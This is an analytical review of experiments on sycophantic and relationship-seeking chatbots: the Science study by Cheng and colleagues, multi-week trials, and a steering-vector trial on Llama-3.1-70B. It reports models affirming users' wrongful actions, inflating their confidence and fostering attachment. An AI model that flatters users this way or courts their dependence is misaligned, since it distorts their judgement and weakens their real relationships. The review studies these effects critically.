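Several research teams have compared more and less sycophantic versions of the same chat model, mostly over a single conversation. The best-known comparison is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in March. The researchers first measured how often models take the user's side, then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test how this affects users. They preregistered all three, meaning they recorded their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance.

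### How often models side with the user

Earlier tests mostly checked whether a model agrees with a false claim, such as that Nice is the capital of France. Cheng and colleagues study social sycophancy, the excessive affirmation of a user's actions, perspective or self-image. A model can be socially sycophantic while disagreeing with the user. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong", the reply "You did what's right for you" contradicts the user but affirms their action.

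Their measure is the action endorsement rate. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, labels each answer according to whether it explicitly endorses what the user did, explicitly declines to endorse it, or does neither. Then

action endorsement rate = endorsing answers / (endorsing answers + non-endorsing answers).

They applied this to 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and three sets of messages.

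| Messages | Number | Human rate | Average model rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for personal advice | 3,027 | 39% | 48% higher |
| Reddit posts whose authors were in the wrong, according to other users | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about potentially harmful acts, such as lying or forging a signature | 6,560 | no baseline | 47% |

The paper's headline finding is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This seems to mean 49 percentage points, because the charts show each model's distance from the human rate, and a rate can't be 51% higher than a human rate of zero in relative terms. If so, models endorsed the user in about 87% of the advice cases where they took a side. The preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gives slightly different figures, 50% overall and 47% for advice, and covers only two of the three experiments, with 1,604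 people.

The rate excludes answers that take no explicit side, which made up about 70% of a typical model's answers to the advice requests. According to the preprint, models still endorsed users far more than humans did when the researchers counted those answers in other ways.

The Reddit result is weaker evidence of flattery than it looks. The researchers chose only posts whose top comment blamed the poster, so the rate at which humans sided with the poster is zero by design. They also made the models answer with only a verdict, so a model answering at random would have sided with the poster 50% of the time. A rate of 51% shows that models often disagree with Reddit, but it isn't enough to tell whether the cause is flattery or poor judgement.

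### A conversation about a real conflict

In the first two experiments, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts. Reddit users had blamed the author of each post, but GPT-4o had not. Participants read either GPT-4o's supportive reply or a rewritten version that blamed them.

In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own, such as one about excluding someone or interfering in someone else's business, and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The sycophantic version had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had instructions to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The sycophantic version endorsed users about as often as commercial models did.

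Participants then rated how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship. The second measure combined their willingness to apologise, to do something to make things better and to change something about themselves. Finally, they rated the model.

| Outcome | First experiment: imagined conflict | Third experiment: real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
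| Willingness to repair | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Quality of the answers | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Trust in the model's competence | +0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) | +0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) | +0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

Each number is the sycophantic score minus the non-sycophantic score, in points on a seven-point scale (0 to 7 for trust), with a 95% interval. In the live conversation, the sycophantic model made people feel about 25% more in the right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

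The first experiment also varied the reply's tone, and the second varied whether participants believed a human or an AI had written it. They trusted the supposed human more, but neither change significantly altered how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. Participants with imagined conflicts also wrote to the other person, and 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault in their messages, compared with 50% of those who had read the sycophantic one.

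This is the clearest short-term evidence of a gap. It shows one change to a model raising approval and intended use while lowering something that plausibly matters to people's lives. Neither the April 2025 ChatGPT update nor the shopping experiment shows this.

### Is less willingness to apologise a loss?

All of these outcomes are intentions people reported right after one conversation. Nobody checked whether participants later apologised, or whether the relationship suffered if they didn't.

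Being less willing to make amends is not always worse for the user. Someone who habitually takes the blame, or whose partner mistreats them, may be better off apologising less. The best evidence that participants owed an apology comes from the imagined conflicts, because Reddit users had blamed the post's author. But participants had no relationship to lose in those conflicts. In the third experiment the relationships were real, but the researchers had deliberately asked about ambiguous situations, so nobody knows who was at fault. Asking both parties a month later whether they had resolved the conflict would help show whether users were worse off.

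The sycophantic model's replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person's perspective. Users need that information even if they turn out to be right, which suggests that the model harmed people's judgement regardless of who was at fault.

It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from flattery. Cheng and colleagues compared the sycophantic model with one instructed to condemn the user, so people may have felt more in the right after the sycophantic conversation partly because the critical model made the comparison group feel guilty. They didn't include a neutral model because they found that people often read "neutral" replies as implicit approval.

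### Would a friend be more honest?

In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial*, Tappin objects to conclusions about harm because they depend on what people would otherwise have done. The human advice in the *Science* study came from strangers on Reddit and professional columnists. Most people with a relationship problem would probably turn to a spouse or friend, who may flatter them more than a chatbot does. If so, even a sycophantic chatbot could leave people less convinced that they were right than a spouse or friend would. Tappin accepts that the experiments are a good way to compare more and less sycophantic AI.

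Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University made a similar point in a July 2026 letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng doubts that highly rated online comments reflect real social life, in which people also flatter each other, and warns that less sycophantic models may seem less empathetic and so attract fewer users. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes the letter at length.

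In their reply to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues say that the right human baseline depends on the role people expect AI to play. Many users treat it as a neutral outside opinion, so a stranger with no stake in the conflict is a reasonable comparison. The result also held with paid online workers as the baseline. They concede that they don't know how close friends would compare. Friends have a relationship to protect, which could make them more flattering or more honest.

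This is a strong objection to the 49% figure and to any claim about how AI advice affects society. It is a weaker objection to the experiments, because a company chooses between versions of its model, not between its model and the user's friends. But no company would release a model that condemns every user, so the experiments probably overstate the effect of a realistic reduction in sycophancy.

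### Three weeks with a neutral alternative

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used a fairer comparison. For their neutral model, they had GPT-4o write an answer without instructions to take a side, then removed any remaining validation in a second step. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, or to no AI. Those with a model had 12 conversations over three weeks about dilemmas such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics where the user's plan might be unwise, so that validation could do harm.

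Compared with the neutral group, people who talked to the sycophantic model felt more understood by it, found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them. But they were less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, p = 0.022). They also came closer to preferring the AI over friends and family for advice, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale.

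The two groups did not differ significantly on many other outcomes, including time spent with others, how well understood they felt by them, intellectual humility and emotional well-being.

This is a gap by the definition used here, since approval rose and no welfare measure improved. But the loss in social satisfaction was small, and the researchers had listed that outcome as exploratory. They suggest that people compared their friends with an unusually understanding chatbot. In the neutral group, people felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the AI, but in the sycophantic group the difference was 0.13.

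The same team ran a one-conversation experiment with 1,099 people. The sycophantic model did not make users blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral model did. This suggests that part of the *Science* result came from comparing the sycophantic model with a condemning one. The experiment isn't a direct replication, though, because blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right.

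### Opinions, puzzles and decisions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with a validating, a challenging or an ordinary version of GPT-4o, or talked to it about cats and dogs (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*). Across the experiments, sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones made them less extreme and less certain. People preferred the sycophantic chatbots and regarded them as unbiased.

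The third experiment separated validation from facts. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, while validation accounted for most of the enjoyment. A chatbot could therefore present both sides of an argument and still keep much of what people enjoy about sycophancy, much like the warm, frank answer in the earlier business-plan example. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), which summarizes these experiments, reports that ordinary chatbots had no effect on attitudes.

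Sycophancy can also mislead people without saying anything false. In a classic puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, people learn that 2, 4, 6 fits a hidden rule and try to work out the rule. Suppose someone guesses "even numbers rising by two" when the rule is "any rising numbers". A chatbot that offers 8, 10, 12 as another example is correct, but the example doesn't reveal the mistake. Batista and Griffiths gave 557 people a modified version of this puzzle in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026). An ordinary chatbot hindered discovery of the rule and inflated confidence about as much as a deliberately sycophantic one. People who saw examples chosen without regard to their guess discovered the rule five times as often.

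The best evidence against a general harm comes from Conlon and Schwardmann, two economists who tested 1,510 Americans on 30 kinds of decision, such as investing money, choosing how much to give a stranger and estimating a tax bill. Each person faced ten of these, said which way they were leaning, and then either decided at once or first talked for about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one. If sycophancy pushes people further the way they already lean, people with opposite leanings should end up further apart.

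| Before deciding | Arguments that supported the user's leaning | Distance between final choices (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | | 1.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot brought people closer together even though it favoured their side. It also made them 0.12 standard deviations more accurate on questions with a correct answer. In the economists' survey of 249 researchers, however, 82% expected a sycophantic chatbot to push people apart.

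Extra sycophancy removed nearly all of this moderating effect. But talking to a chatbot also gave people arguments they had overlooked, and with the ordinary version these arguments influenced them more than the sycophancy did. The result may not extend to personal conflicts, because few of these decisions involved whether the participant was a good person. Conlon and Schwardmann expect that sycophancy could do more harm where people's identity or ego is at stake.

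### How much agreement do users like?

In that experiment, users slightly disliked the extra sycophancy. They rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again (p < 0.10). A company choosing between the two versions by user approval would have picked the less sycophantic one, so approval and welfare did not diverge in this comparison.

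This seems to conflict with the studies in which people preferred flattery. In Ibrahim and colleagues' choice experiment, for example, 500 people briefly tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging model, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. The results probably differ because those studies compared sycophancy with neutrality or criticism, while the economists compared it with a model that was already fairly sycophantic.

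Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared versions of GPT-5.4-mini that were given no special instructions, told to put accuracy before agreement, or told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. In one study, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of these versions. They rated the accuracy-first version below the ordinary one by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust on five-point scales. Ratings of the ordinary and sycophantic versions did not differ significantly.

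Approval therefore seems to rise as a model goes from blunt to agreeable, then level off or fall. Ordinary models already seem to be near the top, roughly where one would expect training on approval to leave them. But Naveed and Fain's instructions changed the model's tone as well as its readiness to agree, so some users may have disliked the accuracy-first version's tone rather than its honesty.

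This study also did not show that the model's agreement harmed users. How often people changed their opinions did not differ significantly between versions. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with the model's feedback, and the quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly either. With about 50 people per version, modest effects could have gone undetected. People lost confidence in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version, compared with 3.6% with the ordinary one. Whether this helped them depends on whether they had been overconfident.

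These studies also give some idea of how sycophantic newer models are. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their participants' standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. All of them gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and there was no significant upward trend from 2024 onwards (p = 0.136). Naveed and Fain showed GPT-5.4-mini 1,591 conflicts, each told once from each side, and it cleared both narrators of blame in 25% of them. This test doesn't depend on Reddit being right about who was to blame, but clearing both narrators is sometimes correct, because in some conflicts neither person is to blame.

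### Can users allow for it?

People could discount flattery, as they do when a salesperson praises their taste, but they would have to notice it first, which may be hard when the wording is restrained. In an example from Stanford University (2026), a user asks whether it was wrong to tell their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed when they weren't. The model called this "unconventional" and suggested that it came from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. In the second *Science* experiment, sycophancy had more influence on people who thought the adviser was objective.

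People recognise strong sycophancy when asked about it in a questionnaire. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than the least sycophantic ones, a very large difference.

But recognising sycophancy may not be enough to prevent its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to the sycophantic model from the *Science* study about a real conflict. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong. They trusted the model's integrity 0.18 standard deviations less than people who saw no banner, and were 0.15 standard deviations less inclined to use it again.

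People who saw the warning felt about as much in the right as before, with a difference of −0.08 standard deviations (95% interval −0.19 to 0.03). Their willingness to repair the relationship also barely changed, at +0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17). The intervals are consistent with a small benefit. But people became more suspicious of the chatbot while its advice influenced them about as much as before, so a company that judged the warning by users' trust would overestimate how well it worked.

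## A four-week trial of relationship-seeking AI

Like sycophancy, relationship-seeking can make a chat model appealing. A relationship-seeking model expresses personality, feelings and personal interest to build a bond with the user. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long trial of how this trait affects people. The researchers, most of them from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, varied how strongly a model sought a relationship and measured liking, wanting and welfare separately. Their trial is probably the closest AI counterpart to the feeding trials at the NIH.

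### Setting the dose with a steering vector

A chat model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer while the model is running:

steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector.

The multiplier λ sets how much of the vector the researchers add. At λ = 1 they add one copy, at λ = −1 they subtract one, and at λ = 0 they leave the model unchanged.

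Kirk and colleagues made their vector for Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. They had three language models write thousands of test cases, each pairing a relationship-seeking answer with a relationship-avoiding one. The relationship-seeking answers included humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and curiosity about the user. A procedure based on DPO then adjusted the vector, not the model itself, until adding it made relationship-seeking answers more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding answers more likely. The trial used five doses of the vector: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

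Instructing a model in words to be friendly or formal would have been simpler than steering it, but participants could have undone the instructions by asking for something else. The researchers simulated conversations in which the user asks the model to change its style partway through, for example to "act more like a tool". Models with written instructions dropped about 4 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking when users asked for less of it. Strongly steered models shifted by less than 0.25 points. Unsteered Llama changed its style as easily as the instructed models, so the trial's main comparison excludes λ = 0 and compares the two warm versions (0.5 and 1) with the two cold ones (−0.5 and −1).

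In a calibration study with 297 people, relationship-seeking rose linearly with λ, and the answers stayed coherent. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed between λ = −1 and λ = 1. But sycophancy on automated tests rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trial used. The warm versions therefore probably also flattered people more, and the trial can't separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery.

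### The design of the trial

Kirk and colleagues recruited a sample of 2,026 UK adults that matched the census on key characteristics. They randomly assigned each person to one of five doses, to one of two topics (emotional and personal matters or UK policy debates), and to a model that either had or did not have access to their earlier chats. Each of the 20 combinations had about 100 people, though every comparison pools many combinations. Participants had a conversation of 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the study.

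A separate group of 1,506 people from the same recruitment pool had one conversation and answered the final questions a month later. The researchers also randomised these people among models and topics, but they did not randomly assign people to one study or the other.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +5.4 (3.4 to 7.5) | Advantage shrank from 11 to 4 |
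| Likeable | +7.4 (5.4 to 9.5) | Advantage shrank |
| Helpful | +0.2 (−1.9 to 2.3) | Stable |
| Sadness when conversations end | +6.0 | Rose for both, faster for warm |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell for both, faster for warm |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 (3.2 to 8.5) | |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.9 (1.7 to 4.1) | Advantage shrank |
| Emotional health, in standard deviations | −0.02 (−0.10 to 0.06) | |
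| Social health, in standard deviations | +0.05 (−0.04 to 0.13) | |

All but the last two rows are in points on a 100-point scale, with 95% intervals where the paper gives them. Giving the model access to earlier chats made little difference to most outcomes, even though 84% of the people whose model had this access noticed the personalisation.

### How liking changed

After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per conversation while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19.

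More than half of that came from people finding the cold models more engaging over time. Engagingness fell by only about 3 points over the month for the warm models. By comparison, among the Dutch volunteers who ate chicken twenty times, liking for it fell by 13 points on a scale of the same length. Relationship-seeking lost some of its appeal relative to the alternative, but it would be too strong to say that people got tired of it.

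Emotional conversations followed a similar pattern. They began 2.7 points more engaging than political ones, but this advantage shrank, and over the whole month they were not significantly more engaging. People also found them 4.3 points less helpful.

Ratings of helpfulness behaved quite differently from ratings of appeal. People found the warm and cold versions equally helpful from start to finish.

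### Three measures of wanting

Kirk and colleagues measured wanting mainly through separation distress, asking people each week how sad they felt when conversations ended. Separation distress was 6 points higher with the warm versions. It also rose by 1.9 points a week on average, and by 0.61 points a week more for each additional unit of λ. The average warm and cold doses are 1.5 units apart, so distress rose about 0.9 points a week faster with the warm versions, which adds up to just under 3 points between the first week and the last.

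Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the model. That week may be the only real test of separation, because in earlier weeks people knew they would be back the next day. But it was also the end of a paid daily routine, and people can be a little sad about that whatever they think of the chatbot. The end of the routine would explain why sadness also rose among people using the cold models, but not why it rose faster among those using the warm ones.

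The second measure was a goodbye test. At the end of the study, participants learned that the servers would shut down, and could either say goodbye to their AI or finish at once. They earned the same either way, so saying goodbye took unpaid time. The test is therefore similar to tasks in which people click to get another snack.

After a month, 44% of participants said goodbye, compared with 28% after a single conversation. Kirk and colleagues describe people as twice as likely to say goodbye after a month, but the odds doubled, while the proportion rose by a factor of about 1.6. The participants who said goodbye after a month had also reported much more sadness at parting than those who left without saying it (66 points against 36), which suggests that the two measures partly reflect the same thing.

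The test is less convincing as evidence about relationship-seeking. Goodbyes were most common at a moderately warm dose but also fairly common at the coldest one, and the overall difference between warm and cold was not significant (p = 0.39). The researchers suggest that people were curious how a formal machine would handle a farewell. Consistent with this, 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2–3.5% at the other doses. If they are right, the test measures curiosity as well as attachment and would be hard to use on its own.

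The third measure was how likely people said they were to seek companionship, social interaction or emotional support from AI in the future. The researchers asked before and after the month and adjusted for the first answer. The warm versions raised this rating by 5.8 points, and emotional conversations raised it by 7.4 points compared with political ones. Neither had a significant effect a month after a single conversation. This is the clearest of the three results because it doesn't depend on the last week's mood and concerns AI in general, not just the model people were about to lose. But it is still a stated intention, and the researchers didn't check what participants did next.

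### The peak at a moderate dose

Most of these effects (engagement ratings, attachment and demand for future companionship) peaked at around λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1. The main comparison averages the two warm doses, so it understates the effects of the more appealing one.

Kirk and colleagues compare the drop at the top of the range to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. A model that claims too much lived experience may put people off. The researchers did not test this explanation, though the calibration study makes it less likely that the answers at λ = 1 were just badly written. With addictive drugs, by contrast, a larger dose usually produces more dependence.

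To compare real products with the steered model, the researchers gave 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had GPT-4.1 score the answers for relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year (95% interval 0.69 to 1.20). The median model from 2025 scored about the same as Llama steered to λ = 0.27 (0.21 to 0.39), which is between no steering and the dose with the greatest effect.

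If companies tune their models by what people find appealing, we would expect models to become more relationship-seeking until they reach the level people like most, and then stop. The trend fits that explanation, but it would also fit a deliberate choice by companies to make their products friendlier. The data don't include any 2026 models, and users might respond differently to two models that score the same on test prompts.

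### Mood and psychosocial health

People felt an average of 2.9 points better after talking to a warm model than after talking to a cold one, but this advantage also shrank over the month. To check for a cumulative benefit, Kirk and colleagues used established questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social connectedness at the start and end, and combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. Relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on either score.

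This is a gap as defined earlier, because approval rose and measured welfare did not. The intervals are narrow enough to rule out a large benefit or harm, but not effects as small as the one from deactivating Facebook before the 2020 election.

The dose of AI was also small. Twenty conversations of 5 to 10 minutes come to between 1 hour 40 minutes and 3 hours 20 minutes over four weeks. The paper's abstract calls this "extensive AI use", but a devoted companion user might spend as long in a day or two. Three hours of conversation with anybody is unlikely to change a person's loneliness scores much.

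Discussing emotional matters for a month left people with slightly worse emotional health than discussing politics did, by 0.09 standard deviations (0.02 to 0.17, p = 0.037). A difference of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 46th.

This could mean that the emotional conversations did harm or that the political ones did good. To find out which, Kirk and colleagues compared each group with people who had discussed the same topic once. The political group scored 0.16 standard deviations higher than its comparison group, while the emotional group scored about the same as its own. They conclude that emotional conversations carry an opportunity cost but are not directly harmful.

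This conclusion is less certain than the 0.09 difference between the groups in the month-long study. Comparisons across studies suggest a difference of about 0.16, which is consistent with the 0.09 only if people in the single-exposure study who talked about politics finished roughly 0.07 below those who talked about feelings. Topic had no significant effect in that study, so the 0.07 may well be chance, but it would make a month of political conversation look better than it was. People who sign up for twenty sessions may also differ from people who sign up for one. It would also be surprising if debating UK policy with a chatbot made people feel better.

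The trial also found that people who talked to the warm versions for a month placed their AI 14 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, one of the largest effects in the study. They also agreed more that AI in general seems conscious (by 11 points) and that it is conscious (by 5 points), though most remained sceptical. These changes could count as a loss of welfare on an objective list account that values accurate beliefs, but only if they made people's beliefs less accurate.

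### Four kinds of user

Kirk and colleagues checked whether the same people who came to like the AI less also came to want it more, which averages can't show. They estimated two slopes for each participant, one for liking (how engaging and likeable they found the model each day) and one for wanting (their sadness at parting each week), and grouped people by whether each slope was positive or negative.

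| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 44.8% (aligned engagement) | 12.7% (satiation) |
| **Liking fell** | 23.4% (dependency) | 19.1% (aligned disengagement) |

The researchers worry about the 23.4% of participants whose wanting rose while their liking fell. This pattern was more common with the warm versions than with the cold ones (odds ratio 1.32, one-sided p = 0.012).

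An odds ratio is hard to picture, so they converted it into a number needed to harm, or NNH. Epidemiologists use this for the number of people who must be exposed to a risk for one extra person to come to harm:

NNH = 1 / (risk if exposed − risk if not exposed).

The conversion needs a base rate, and the published figures imply that about 21% of people on the cold versions had the dependency pattern, which gives odds of 0.21 / 0.79 = 0.266. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 1.32 gives odds of 0.351 on the warm versions, or a probability of 0.351 / 1.351 = 26%. The difference is 5 percentage points, so about one more person shows the pattern for every 20 who talk to a warm version instead of a cold one.

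This number is sensitive to small changes in the odds ratio. At an odds ratio of 1.28, it would be 23. The p-value implies a 95% interval for the odds ratio of roughly 1.04 to 1.68, so the data are consistent with anything from one extra case in 10 people to one in about 160. The effect was larger when Kirk and colleagues compared people who discussed emotional topics with warm models to people who discussed political topics with cold models. That comparison, the nearest to real AI companionship, gave one extra case in 12 people.

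The profiles warrant caution because each wanting slope rests on only four weekly readings, and the last week's reading raised most of the slopes. The classification also counts any change, however small, so someone whose liking fell by half a point over the month and whose sadness rose by half a point is in the dependency group.

Second, a group of this size would appear even if liking and wanting were unrelated. Wanting rose for 68.2% of people and liking fell for 42.5%, so 0.682 × 0.425 = 29% would fall into the dependency group by chance. The observed figure is lower, at 23%, because people whose liking rose tended to be the ones whose wanting rose. It is therefore not evidence of a distinct type of user. The comparison between warm and cold is more informative, since noise in the slopes should affect both. The researchers also compared the size of the difference between each person's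 wanting and liking slopes, which is a good answer to the worry about tiny changes. The difference was moderately larger in the companionship conditions, by 0.44 to 0.65 standard deviations.

Finally, "harm" in this number means a pattern of ratings. Nobody has shown that the one extra person in 20 was lonelier, more depressed or less able to stop.

### Is it dependence?

Anna Gausen of the AI Security Institute presented the trial on the day the paper came out. In Gausen (2025), *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, she said that people "actually sought more AI companionship even as they were enjoying it less", and that relationships with AI lead to self-reinforcing loops of attachment. The paper's claims are weaker. Participants said they were more likely to seek companionship, and the evidence for a loop is a correlation between that intention and sadness at parting.

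Participants had little room to seek more of the AI during the trial, because the schedule fixed how often and roughly how long they talked. Unlike the NIH feeding trials, this trial therefore didn't measure how much people consume when they are free to choose. It also can't show dependence, which requires that people keep seeking the AI or find it hard to give up. Letting people choose how long to talk, or offering them further access in exchange for some tedious work, would have come much closer to measuring these things.

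Sadness at parting is also a normal part of caring about someone. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies by a team led by the psychologists Onour Impram and Attila Szabo. In attachment theory, distress at separation is one of four functions of a bond, along with wanting to stay close, turning to the other for comfort, and using the relationship as a secure base from which to explore the world. The reviewers found that the studies did not establish either true attachment or addiction. They reserve the term "problematic use" for people who lose control of a habit, let it crowd out the rest of life, or carry on despite harm.

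*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) argues the opposite, that all four markers of attachment appear among users of AI companions. Even if that is right, it doesn't make the attachment unhealthy, since people are also attached to their spouses.

Kirk and colleagues anticipate this objection. They agree that early excitement fades and attachment deepens in a good marriage, but they note that the partners also come to understand each other better. In their trial, people felt less understood by the AI as the weeks went by, and the decline was steeper with the warm versions. This is their best argument that the pattern differs from ordinary attachment. But the decline was only about 2 points larger over the month, and people felt 10 points better understood by the warm versions on average, so they still felt better understood by the warm versions than by the cold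 ones at the end.

Participants whose social health was worse at the start found the AI less engaging but wanted more AI companionship afterwards, which is roughly what Muldoon and Parke's account of lonely users would predict. This is a correlation, however, and it held across the conditions. The researchers also tested whether participants' characteristics changed the effect of companion-like conditions, and none of the 104 tests was significant after correction for the number of tests. The trial found no evidence that relationship-seeking affects lonely people more than others, although it was probably too small to detect modest differences.

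Nobody seems to have repeated the trial yet. Of its results, the increase in demand has the most independent support. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) reports on a 28-day study with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day. Among those who had personal conversations, preference for AI as a source of support rose by 11.6% and preference for humans fell by 10.3%. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) finds a similar shift right after a single emotional conversation with an AI. Single conversations in the UK trial did not shift preferences lastingly, so the immediate effect may fade unless people keep talking to the AI.

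Evidence for the separation of liking and wanting is weaker. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year. Their self-rated dependence on AI rose from 6.0 to 6.9 on a scale from 5 to 20, while both their positive and negative attitudes towards AI became less strong. This looks like the same pattern over a longer period, but their stated motivation to use AI also fell, which one would not expect if wanting had grown. The study had no comparison group, so the changes could also reflect AI becoming an ordinary part of work.

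### What a single session gets wrong

The trial suggests that developers who measured approval in a single session would correctly conclude that people like the warm versions more, but would overestimate by how much. The warm versions' advantage in engagement was nearly three times as large in the first session as in the twentieth.

This failure is milder than in the invented tea test, because the warm models were still ahead after a month. The cold models would have caught up after about 12 more sessions if the trend had continued in a straight line, but nothing in the data shows that it would have.

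The exaggeration still matters because preference training amplifies any lead in the ratings. In an invented example, each point of engagement adds 0.04 to an answer's reward, β is 0.25, and the starting model is warm half the time. With the first session's 11-point lead, the reward difference is 0.44 and the trained model is warm 85% of the time. With the twentieth session's 4-point lead, the difference is 0.16 and the trained model is warm 65% of the time. Collecting ratings later would reduce the shift towards warmth but not reverse it.

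Both the question developers ask and when they ask it matter. A company that asked people in the first session how engaging the model was would have chosen a warm version, whereas asking how helpful it was would have shown no difference between the versions, either then or a month later. Helpfulness ratings came no closer to measuring welfare than engagement ratings did, but novelty did not inflate them.

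The colder models may still be a commercial risk. The participants who grew to like them were paid to use them on a schedule, and Kirk and colleagues say it is unclear whether ordinary users would stay long enough to do the same.

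## Trials of chatbot use against other activities

The UK trial compared warm and cold versions of one model, so it can't show whether people would have been better off doing something else. Other researchers have randomly assigned people either to use a chatbot or to keep a journal, play word games or text a stranger. Their results depend heavily on what the other group did and how soon afterwards they measured the effects.

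### Voice, topic and minutes of use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week ChatGPT trial with 981 participants, which MIT ran with OpenAI. The trial had no comparison group assigned to another activity, though people often cite it as evidence about chatbot use in general. Each participant was randomly assigned to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the model, or about 11 per person per day.

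The researchers found no significant effect of voice or topic on loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on AI or problematic use. This is mildly reassuring, because a company might add an engaging voice to make a product more appealing. But with about 327 people per mode, the trial could easily have missed a difference of 0.1 standard deviations.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, people became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the month, averaged over all conditions. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) point out that without a group that didn't use the chatbot, the study can't rule out that these changes had nothing to do with it.

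Participants who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes on all four measures. This is a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised trial, because participants were randomly assigned a voice and topic but chose how long to use the chatbot beyond the required five minutes a day.

An invented example shows how misleading this could be. Suppose the chatbot has no effect on anyone. Half the participants go through a break-up or an illness during the month. They finish with a loneliness score of 50 and chat for 12 minutes a day because their evenings are empty. The other half finish at 40 and chat for 6 minutes a day. The heavier users are 10 points lonelier, and adjusting for loneliness at the start wouldn't remove the difference, because the break-ups and illnesses came later.

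Heavy use may still do harm. To test this, researchers have to assign how much people use a chatbot, as in the trial where people gave up ChatGPT for two weeks.

Adjusting for minutes of use can also distort comparisons between randomly assigned groups. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion analysis, made this adjustment and linked voice to less loneliness than text. But the mode may change how long people talk. If it does, the adjusted analysis compares different kinds of people across the groups.

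### Three weeks of Replika or word games

Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing *New York Times* word games such as Wordle. Participants submitted screenshots as proof and averaged 6.6 days a week. The analysis covered the 155 who finished.

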